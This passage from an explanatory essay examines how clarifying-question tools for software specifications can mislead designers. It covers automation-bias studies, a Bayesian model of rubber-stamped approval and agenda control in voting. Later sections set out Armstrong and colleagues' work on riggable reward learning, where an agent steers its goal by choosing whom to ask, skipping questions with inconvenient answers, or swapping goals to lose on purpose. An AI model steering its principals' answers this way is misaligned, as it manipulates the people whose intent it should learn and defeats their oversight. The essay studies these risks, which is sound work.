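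Showing a designer both wordings side by side can help establish whether they had an intention before they were asked. If they did, they should recognise one of their two answers as a slip; otherwise they may see only that the answers conflict. Gaines recounts Kahneman's recollection that public-health professionals responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned that their choices as a group had depended on the wording. They apparently accepted that something was wrong, but could not tell from the inconsistency which choice to keep. The test is imperfect because people may form an intention and then believe they had it all along.

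### When it is reasonable to follow the wording

McKenzie and colleagues argue that wording often carries information that people would be unreasonable to ignore, whereas both accounts so far treat it as a source of distortion. Speakers are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and to quote a treatment's survival rate if more patients survive than under the old treatment. A listener who hears about survival can therefore infer that the new treatment is probably better. This inference partly explains framing effects, since they weaken when researchers block it.

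Defaults carry information in the same way. In another experiment, participants who were willing to donate their organs were much more likely than others to make donation the default when they had to set the policy. So people who treat a default as a recommendation are often right about what the person who set it intended.

*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* argues that responding differently to two wordings should count as an irrational bias only if the wordings are *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Wordings can be logically equivalent and still fail this test, as survival and mortality rates do.

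Whether the reply applies to a specification tool depends on how the tool chooses its presentation. Kiro always puts the existing requirement first, so its position doesn't indicate which option is right. Designers who take the first option as a recommendation are making an inference that works with people but not with Kiro. A language model that turns a formal question into English may mention a patient in pain for reasons unrelated to this hospital. Spec Kit's recommendations do contain information, since they draw on industry practice and similar projects.

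The value of that information depends on whether the designer already has an intention. If the hospital has decided that nurse doses count, the fact that most pumps leave them out is irrelevant to what the hospital meant, and a designer who follows the recommendation gives a wrong answer. If the hospital has never considered the matter, it is sensible to consult common practice, and a designer who follows it may be making a good decision. In both cases, the tool receives the same answer and records it as what the designer intended.

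## Accepting the system's suggested reading without checking it

A designer's "yes" to Spec Kit's recommendation about nurse doses looks the same whether or not the designer thought about it first. The answer's value depends on how often people accept wrong recommendations. Researchers were measuring this with simulated cockpit aids long before language models could give advice.

### Two kinds of error

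Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong suggestion. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

If a tool wrongly recommends leaving nurse doses out of the pump's limit and the designer agrees, the designer makes an error of commission. A designer who relies on the tool to find the ambiguities makes an error of omission if the tool never asks what "an hour" means and the designer never thinks of doses at 1:59 and 2:01. The error of omission is harder to find afterwards because there is no recorded question or answer to review.

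*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

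On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them every time. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because it helped on the other 88 events more than it hurt on these 12.

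In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that having a second person share the monitoring did not reduce either error, nor did showing the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Students who were taught about the two errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

The students had several things to do at once, which probably made matters worse. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A designer who gets a specification question while writing code is in a similar position, but usually has more than a few seconds to respond.

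### Trials of AI advice

Physicians also follow wrong advice from language models. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating its output critically. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

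Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Because every physician had access to ChatGPT, this difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Even a physician who ignored all three flawed recommendations might have scored lower than the other group, because they would have had no help on those cases.

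A mammogram experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* has the same limitation but found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Trained radiologists are unlikely to do that badly without any suggestion, so the wrong ones presumably misled many of them. A designer who first receives a few sensible recommendations may be similarly unprepared for a bad one.

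*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that compared AI advice with a baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. If this holds for specifications, designers will accept recommendations most readily on long, complicated questions, where they are also more likely to misunderstand what they are accepting.

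People also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' reasoning. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial's 50 physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Some physicians may have disregarded good answers, while others may have prompted the model poorly and never received them.

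*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Human-factors researchers call the neglect of useful automation *disuse*, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. When a specification question has only two readings, rejecting a correct recommendation does as much damage as accepting a wrong one, because the designer ends up with the wrong reading either way.

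Asking people afterwards whether the advice influenced them does not help much. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Those who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the rest did, so they could tell that it had changed their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them.

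Designers may be less susceptible than these figures suggest, because they know their own projects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. A few studies did find the bias under those conditions, but their evidence was much weaker. The mammogram experiment is a clear exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

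### How clarifying questions affect the later check

All of these experiments tested how people react to advice, but a specification tool asks questions before presenting a finished specification for approval. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether answering clarifying questions changes how carefully people check what comes next.

In the study, 180 people recruited online each used a simulated AI assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts, each with a stated requirement and a preference left open. For a smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it.

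Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts. The other half got the response straight away. Each response was about 200 words, with one paragraph for each part. The researchers had written all the paragraphs in advance with the help of language models. If a participant had answered the question about a part, the paragraph for that part always matched the answer. Otherwise, the software picked one of the two preferences at random.

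Each participant saw three responses, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a participant who wanted to install the lock personally might read a plan for doing so in which the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, and the instructions told participants to check the response against them. Participants then either accepted the response unchanged, or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant.

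| | No questions | Two questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.003 |
| Mean time evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | 0.024 |
| Responses for which participants opened a source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Flawed responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Flawed paragraphs accepted | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
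| Flawed responses where the participant named the flaw | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Flawed responses where the participant later reported having noticed the flaw | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |

In the statistical model, reviews took 23% less time after questions than without them. This reduction is smaller than the raw averages suggest because the model uses logarithms of the times, which gives very slow reviews less influence.

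Acceptance among participants who answered questions was 15 points higher for correct responses and 13 points higher for flawed ones, so they were hardly better or worse at telling the two apart. Part of the increase was a real benefit, because the responses matched their preferences better. The share of responses that participants asked to change for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%.

This benefit also makes the comparison between 39% and 52% harder to interpret. A participant who missed the two-week delay but asked for a different lock did not accept the response unchanged, so the 39% leaves out some people who overlooked the flaw. Better measures of checking are whether participants accepted the flawed paragraph and whether they named the flaw. Both differed in the same direction, but neither difference was significant. The experiment therefore shows that people spent less time on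 the response after answering questions, but only suggests that they found fewer flaws overall.

The evidence is stronger when the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about:

| | No questions | Questions, flaw in another part | Questions, flaw in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed response accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Flawed paragraph accepted | 57% | 59% | 72% |
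| Participant named the flaw | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Participant later reported having noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

The differences between the last two columns are significant for the first three rows (p = 0.019, 0.037 and 0.019) but not for the fourth (p = 0.31). When the flaw was in the part no question had covered, participants accepted it and named it about as often as people who had answered no questions. So most of the added risk seems to lie in the matters the assistant asks about.

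Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make a matter feel settled, as it does in conversation between people. Alternatively, a paragraph that visibly follows the participant's own choice may look like a considered reply that doesn't need a closer look. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the paragraphs about matters covered by the questions were also the ones tailored to the participant. Greater trust in the assistant does not seem to be the cause, since trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. However, participants who had answered questions felt better understood and felt less need to double-check.

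After the experiment, the researchers explained each planted flaw and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the flawed paragraph in 92% of the cases where they said they had noticed nothing, 90% of those where they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 24% of those where they said they had noticed the specific flaw. Such memories are unreliable, especially once someone has explained the answer, but they suggest that a vague doubt rarely stops people from accepting a paragraph.

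### Why asking can weaken the approval of a specification

Suppose the hospital's instructions say that the 10 mg limit applies to any 60-minute period. The tool asks whether nurse doses count, and the designer says they do. The finished specification reads "no more than 10 mg in any clock hour, including clinician doses". It follows the designer's answer but breaks the hospital's instructions, as the plan for the smart lock did. A designer who sees the phrase about clinician doses may recognise their earlier answer and stop reading.

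Accepting a suggested reading without checking it matters because several tools, including VeriMed and Spec Kit, rely on the designer's final approval. In Siu and colleagues' experiments, people were bad at approving finished specifications even though no clarifying questions were involved.

The rates from the smart-lock experiment give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose 40 out of 100 specifications are flawed when the tool asks nothing, and designers accept 39% of the flawed ones, or about 16. If they accept 52% after answering questions, the questions must reduce the number of flawed specifications by more than a quarter, to below 30, for designers to accept fewer of them than before. The questions can probably do that if most flaws come from ambiguities that the tool asks about. If most come from translation mistakes that no question addresses, asking could lead designers to accept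 more flawed specifications.

Designers may not behave like these participants, whose decisions would never affect them. A hospital's designer has more at stake and more expertise, but also has to check a document that is longer and more technical than 200 words about a lock. The researchers chose flaws that were relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that required comparing the response with a source.

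The experiment also did not test what happens when the designer's own answer is wrong. If the designer mistakenly said that nurse doses don't count, the finished specification will repeat the mistake. A final review seems unlikely to catch it, because the tool had already asked about the matter and the text agrees with what the designer remembers saying.

### How much an acceptance is worth

A simple model shows how much a tool should learn when a designer accepts its recommendation. Suppose the recommended reading is the intended one with probability p. With probability r, the designer accepts it whether or not it is right, and otherwise answers truthfully.

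If the recommendation is right, the designer always accepts it, either truthfully or out of habit. If it is wrong, the designer accepts it with probability r. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted recommendation is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)r).

With p = 0.7, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3r).

| r | Recommendations accepted | Accepted recommendations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% |
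| 0.1 | 73% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

Accepting a recommendation multiplies the odds that it is right by 1/r. At r = 0.5, the odds double from 7:3 to 14:3. At r = 0.9, they rise by about 11%, so the answer adds little evidence that the recommendation is right.

Current tools discard every reading that conflicts with the designer's answer, which assumes that r = 0. If r is 0.9, the designer accepts 97 out of 100 recommendations, and the tool records all 97 as confirmed even though 27 are wrong. If the tool also uses its acceptance rate to estimate how often its recommendations are right, the estimate will be 97% instead of 70%.

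The errors add up over a session, as they did for Socrates. If a designer accepts five recommendations in a row and the questions are independent, the probability that all five are right is 38% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 0.9.

The assumption that designers otherwise answer correctly is generous, because even those who think about the question make mistakes. If they get two-option questions wrong 11.5% of the time, the overall error rate in the Socrates study, then at r = 0.5 an accepted recommendation is right 80% of the time instead of 82%. Rejections change more, because 23% of rejected recommendations are then right, whereas in the simple model none are.

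A rejection is still much stronger evidence than an acceptance. With these numbers, accepting a recommendation multiplies the odds that it is right by about 1.7, while rejecting it divides them by almost 8. The weighting method that Nowak describes assumes the same error rate for every answer, so it would give the two equal weight as evidence. A tool that marks recommendations should change the weights less after an acceptance than after a rejection, but this requires an estimate of r, which the tool cannot get from ordinary use alone.

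Repeating the question helps only if the same designer sometimes checks the recommendation and sometimes doesn't. Suppose r = 0.5 because the designer checks half the time, independently on each occasion. A second acceptance then raises the probability that the recommendation is right from 82% to 90%. If r = 0.5 because half of all designers accept everything, the probability stays at 82%, because those designers would accept again whether or not the recommendation was right.

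### When accepting without checking is reasonable

Accepting a suggestion without checking it may be reasonable, because checking takes time and most checks find nothing when the system is nearly always right. Suppose a check takes two minutes and would catch 80% of wrong recommendations. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, checking catches an error once in every 25 questions, so it saves time only if an uncaught error would waste more than 50 minutes. A wrong endpoint in a temperature range might take less time than that to fix later, but a limit that allows an overdose could kill someone.

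The NASA aid gave correct guidance on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it without checking would have scored 88, better than the average of 84 without the aid. In that sense, following it was reasonable. But the gauges were always right and took only a glance to read, so a student who checked them whenever the aid gave guidance could have scored higher.

Designers may have less reason to trust a specification tool's suggested answers than its general record suggests. Kiro generates a question only when its translations of a sentence disagree, so its questions concern the requirements it interprets least consistently. A designer who has seen the tool translate 50 clear requirements correctly may expect its recommendation about nurse doses to be just as good, although those 50 were easier.

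A designer who adopts common practice because the hospital has no policy on nurse doses has considered whether the recommendation suits that hospital, so this is not rubber-stamping. If the hospital does have a policy, a designer who accepts the recommendation without checking the policy fails to use the one source of information that the tool lacks.

The tool may be unable to distinguish a designer who defers for good reasons from one who isn't paying attention. A designer who accepts every recommendation because they think the tool is usually right has r = 1 in the model, however sensible that policy may be. Their answers only repeat the tool's guesses, so an accurate record would show that the designer left the choice to the tool. If the answers are recorded as "confirmed by the designer", colleagues may think that two independent judgments agreed when there was only one.

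### Why a high acceptance rate does not prove rubber-stamping

If designers accept 97% of a tool's recommendations, much as Claude Code users approve the great majority of permission prompts, it is tempting to conclude that they aren't reading them. But in the model, very different situations produce the same rate:

| Recommendations that are right (p) | Accepted regardless (r) | Acceptance rate | Accepted recommendations that are right |
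|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 85% | 0.8 | 97% | 88% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 97% | 72% |

In the first row, designers check every recommendation and the tool is excellent. In the last row, they check one in ten. The acceptance rate depends on both p and r, so neither can be determined from it alone.

People may also check at a different point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved an agent's actions automatically more often than other users, but also interrupted it more often. A designer might similarly accept every recommendation and then check the finished specification closely, although the experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the check would be thorough.

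A high acceptance rate doesn't show that people approve of what they accept. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a designer accepts the clock hour in three projects, a tool should therefore be cautious about making it the standard reading for the fourth.

Visible effort is not good evidence of a proper check either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though they were much better at finding defects in some than in others. A designer who opens the specification, runs three sample cases and approves it could still have missed the only case where the readings differ.

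To measure rubber-stamping, researchers need to know which suggestions are wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, in three versions of a permission system, participants approved 40%, 46% and 67% of the agent actions that appeared in prompts and went beyond what they should have allowed. The highest rate was among people who had written their own permission rules beforehand. This difference does not show that writing rules made them careless, because those rules also determined which actions appeared in prompts.

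Even these percentages mix people who didn't look with people who looked and judged wrongly. Recording a person's own answer first, as Rosbach and colleagues did with the pathologists, is one way to identify the suggestion's influence. For the pump, a designer would say whether nurse doses count, and only then see a recommendation. If the designer answers "yes" and later accepts a recommendation that says "no", either the recommendation contained a good reason to reconsider or the designer has abandoned a correct answer. Either way, the tool has two conflicting answers, which is a reason to ask which one the hospital wants.

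## How the choice of questions can decide the outcome

A specification depends not only on the designer's answers but also on which questions the system asks, in what order, and whom it asks. A designer can therefore read every question carefully, ignore the recommendation, answer truthfully and still end up with a specification that somebody else effectively chose. *Steering* means choosing questions, options or their order, deliberately or not, so that the answers favour a particular outcome. It doesn't require false or slanted wording.

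### The order of the questions

The designer is often a group. Suppose three people have to agree whether the pump measures an hour as a clock hour (A), a rolling 60 minutes (B) or Hospira's 6-minute blocks (C).

- The ward manager ranks them A > B > C, because clock hours are easiest to check against a chart.
- The anaesthetist ranks them B > C > A, because two large doses close together are the main danger.
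- The engineer ranks them C > A > B, in order of how easy they are to program.

The system asks the group to choose between two readings at a time and discards the one that loses the vote. Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every reading loses to one of the others.

| First question | Winner | Second question | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | A or C? | C |
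| B or C? | B | B or A? | A |
| C or A? | C | C or B? | B |

The reading that the system holds back until the second question always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore make any of the three readings win, even though every vote is honest and has a two-to-one majority. A third question would reveal the cycle, but the loop ends after two because only one reading is left.

With a fourth reading, the group can even end up with a result that all three members like less than an option they voted on earlier. Let D be the rolling limit whose count resets whenever a nurse changes the syringe, and suppose everyone ranks it just below B, the plain rolling limit. The system first asks "A or B?", and A wins. C then beats A, and D beats C because the ward manager and the anaesthetist both prefer it. The pump therefore gets D, although all three members prefer B.

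Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call this *agenda control*. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, a series of two-way votes can lead to virtually any option, including ones like D. The agenda setter's power may be smaller in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller's *Limits on Agenda Control* found that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' preferences than away from it.

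Designers who know the order in advance can vote strategically. If the first question is "A or B?", they can work out that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B, so the ward manager should vote for B despite preferring A, and the pump gets B instead of C. But the order still decides the outcome. If all three look ahead, starting with "B or C?" leads to C, and starting with "C or A?" leads to A.

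A system that picks each question after seeing the previous answer has more power over the outcome than one with a fixed list. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) gives an example with four policies and voters who look ahead. With a fixed order, the person who sets the agenda can get her second choice. If she waits for each result and then proposes the policy she likes best among those that would beat the current winner, she can get her first choice in three rounds. Specification tools already adapt their questions to earlier answers, though they do so to narrow down the possible readings of the specification.

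A chair who decides which pairs of options a committee votes on, until it has ranked them all, can steer the result without knowing how members will vote. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) proves that she can do as well as a chair who knows every vote in advance. To get the best winner she can, she starts with her two least favourite options, then puts the winner against her third least favourite, and continues up to her favourite. For the pump, a system that scores highest with A would ask "B or C?" and then put the winner against A. The proof assumes that people's answers don't depend on what they voted on before.

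Curello and Sinander point out that the committee could also be a single leader with inconsistent judgements, whose "crafty advisor" asks for comparisons in a well-chosen order. A designer whose choices shift with the framing of each question could be inconsistent in this way. If a designer's ranking is consistent, the order of two-way questions doesn't affect the outcome, because the favourite wins every comparison it is in.

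The same is true of a group if one reading beats each of the others head to head. Nobody can then change the result by reordering the votes, according to *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda in group decision* (2009). This protection depends on asking about pairs. A tool could instead offer one reading at a time and stop at the first that a majority accepts. According to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015), a reading that would beat all the others is then certain to win only if it comes last or second to last. Suppose the anaesthetist wants B, while the ward manager and the engineer each have B as their second choice, after A and C respectively. If the tool offers B first, the ward manager and the engineer may both reject it, hoping to get their favourite, even though B would beat A or C in a direct vote. The same paper shows that a computer can quickly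 find an order that makes a given reading win, if one exists.

People do use this power when they have it. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on its aircraft fleet. In a laboratory experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, described in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs ordered proposals in their own favour and were only weakly punished.

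### Questions that nobody asks

Engineers have to build the pump one way or another, so every ambiguity gets resolved. If the system doesn't ask the designer about an ambiguity, it resolves it by assumption. Suppose the pump's requirements contain 12 independent two-way ambiguities, which makes 4,096 possible readings. If the system stops after five questions, the designer's answers reduce these to 128. The system then settles on one of the 128 by making the other seven decisions itself, though the record shows only the designer's five.

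Some questions have to be left out, because a designer who had to answer them all would answer badly. But the rule for leaving questions out can favour certain outcomes, even if no one intends it to. Spec Kit ranks questions by impact multiplied by uncertainty, and the model estimates both. Suppose it gives the question about nurse doses an impact of 9 out of 10 but is only 10% uncertain of the answer. It gives a question about screen brightness an impact of 2 but is 50% uncertain. The scores are 0.9 and 1.0, so brightness comes first. If the model is overconfident about nurse doses, it will tend to impose its assumption when it should have asked the designer.

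Leaving out cases also affects which case represents an ambiguity. In the earlier example of a hospital whose pump must never refuse a nurse, each of two possible test cases led to a different wrong specification, even though the designer answered correctly. A system that could predict the designer's answers could select one of those specifications by choosing which case to leave out.

### Choosing whom to ask

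A system can also steer the outcome by asking the person whose answer suits it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, for agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. A *history* hₙ = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ lists the agent's actions and the observation that follows each one. The goal is a *reward function* R, which gives a score to a complete history. For a specification tool, an action could be asking a particular person a question, and the observation would be the answer. Each reading of the specification corresponds to a reward function that scores pumps by that reading.

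A *learning process* ρ is a rule that assigns a probability P(R | hₙ, ρ) to each reward function R once the history hₙ is complete. In the simplest example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer, which is either "banker" or "doctor". The banker reward function is worth 10 and the doctor one is worth 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

The child's belief about the parents before asking is what matters. This belief, ξ, is a probability distribution over *environments* μ, each of which specifies what both parents would say.

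| The child's belief | Career if the child asks the mother | Career if the child asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either career equally likely | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% banker | 0% banker | Riggable |

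A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Formally, let e(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) R be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history hₙ. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history hₘ, the expected value

Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e(hₙ), summed over all complete histories hₙ,

is the same for every policy π, meaning every rule for choosing actions. In the last row of the table it is not, because the child gets to pick a career by picking a parent.

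A process is *uninfluenceable* if some fact about the environment determines the right reward function, and the answers only provide evidence about that fact. Formally, there must be a distribution P(R | η, μ), which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | hₙ, ξ), summed over all environments μ.

There is a fact about which career was right all along when the parents agree, but not when all four combinations of their answers are possible. If the mother says banker and the father says doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine.

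For the pump, suppose the system can ask either the ward manager or the pharmacist whether nurse doses count. If the hospital has a policy that both of them know, the process is uninfluenceable, and it makes no difference whom the system asks. If there is no policy and the system considers each of them equally likely to say yes or no, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. If instead the system has learned from past projects that the ward manager will say no and the pharmacist yes, the process is riggable. The last two cases differ only in how well the system can predict the answers, so a more capable system can make an unriggable process riggable.

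Riggable processes can produce behaviour that is bad under every reading. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. A child who maximises expected reward still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better for both a future banker and a future doctor. Similarly, a system might delay a project for a week until the ward manager returns from holiday, even though the pharmacist is available and the delay is harmful under both readings. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens with an unriggable process, and that it would happen with every riggable one if the reward functions were suitably relabelled.

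### Why the right average is not enough

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its colour. On heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win. On tails, it plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because its goal is then always for its opponent to win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

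The equivalent for a specification tool would be to record every "yes" as "no" and every "no" as "yes". Suppose half of all hospitals want nurse doses to count, and each hospital ordered a new pump because it wants the opposite of what its current one does. The tool would still record each reading half the time, but every specification would be wrong and would describe the pump the hospital already owns. A developer who checks only whether the tool favours one reading overall would find no problem.

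Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. An agent that maximises expected reward has the same best policy under both.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "fact" that the constructed process learns about can be strange. Take the child who considers all four combinations equally likely. If both parents would answer "banker", the right reward function under the construction is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. If the parents would disagree, it is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. These average out correctly. When the mother says "banker", the two remaining environments give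 (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 times the banker function and (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0 times the doctor function. But no hospital intends one and a half times one reading minus half of another. The converse also covers the chess agent, which would still lose on purpose. A designer's answers about a specification therefore need to be evidence of what the designer intends, and not just of some fact that makes the equations work.

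### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence that function. If it is told to maximise the function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the function itself. But if it is told to maximise the function the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing, because it doesn't change what the envelope would have contained.

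The general construction fixes a default policy π in advance. In each environment, the right reward function is whatever the original process would have learned under π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) P(R | hₙ, ρ), summed over all complete histories hₙ.

The agent may do something other than π, but its actions then only help it find out what π would have revealed.

The experiment to test this used a simulated agent on a small grid. The father was one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. To the north was money, worth 10 points to a banker, and to the south was a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and treated the two careers as equally likely if it asked neither. For the counterfactual agent, the right career was whatever the mother would say, because its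 default policy was to go straight to her. Both agents learned by trial and error over 1,000 training runs.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Standard agent | Its own estimate of its score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once (9.9) |
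| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once (0.9) |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer (5.0) |
| Both agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Does the same (5.2) |

In the first row, the standard agent asks a pointless question. It already knows the mother's answer, but that answer counts only once she gives it. A specification tool could likewise ask the ward manager about nurse doses purely to get a convenient answer on record. In the second row, the agent avoids a question because it knows the answer would be inconvenient. Until it asks, the money is worth half of 10, while a confirmed "doctor" would leave it with at most 1. A system that settles open questions by its own assumptions has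 the same reason not to ask about nurse doses when it expects the designer to choose the harder reading.

The counterfactual agent scores better partly by definition, because the researchers chose the mother's answer as the standard for both agents. For the pump, someone would also have to choose a standard, for example by deciding in advance that the right reading is whatever the pharmacist's answers to ten fixed questions in a fixed order would have produced. This takes control away from the system, but the questionnaire could still be a poor one. If three designers' preferences form a cycle, a fixed order still picks a winner arbitrarily.

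The counterfactual agent also skips questions when it already has the answers. In the simulation, those answers were always correct. A tool built this way has no incentive to avoid a question, but if it wrongly predicted the pharmacist's answer, it would build the wrong pump without asking, much as Kiro adopts the most common reading when its translations mostly agree.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. But designers often realise halfway through that they need to add a question, consult a colleague or withdraw an answer, and a tool that prevented this would be less able to correct mistakes.

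### Persuading a careful designer

The designers discussed so far answer without considering why the system chose that question. A designer who does consider it has some protection, and a result from economics shows how much.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which questions to ask an expert witness, and must report the full result honestly. The judge knows the design.

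Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

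The judge's average belief stays at 30%, because it is 50% for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40 (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). The average stays the same for every investigation, because a person who updates correctly on evidence cannot expect it to move their belief in a particular direction. The same kind of condition makes a learning process unriggable. Both conditions keep the average fixed, but the results in individual cases can still change a great deal.

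The investigation helps the prosecutor but not the judge, who is wrong about 30 defendants either way. Acquitting everyone would have freed 30 guilty defendants, and following the investigation convicts 30 innocent ones.

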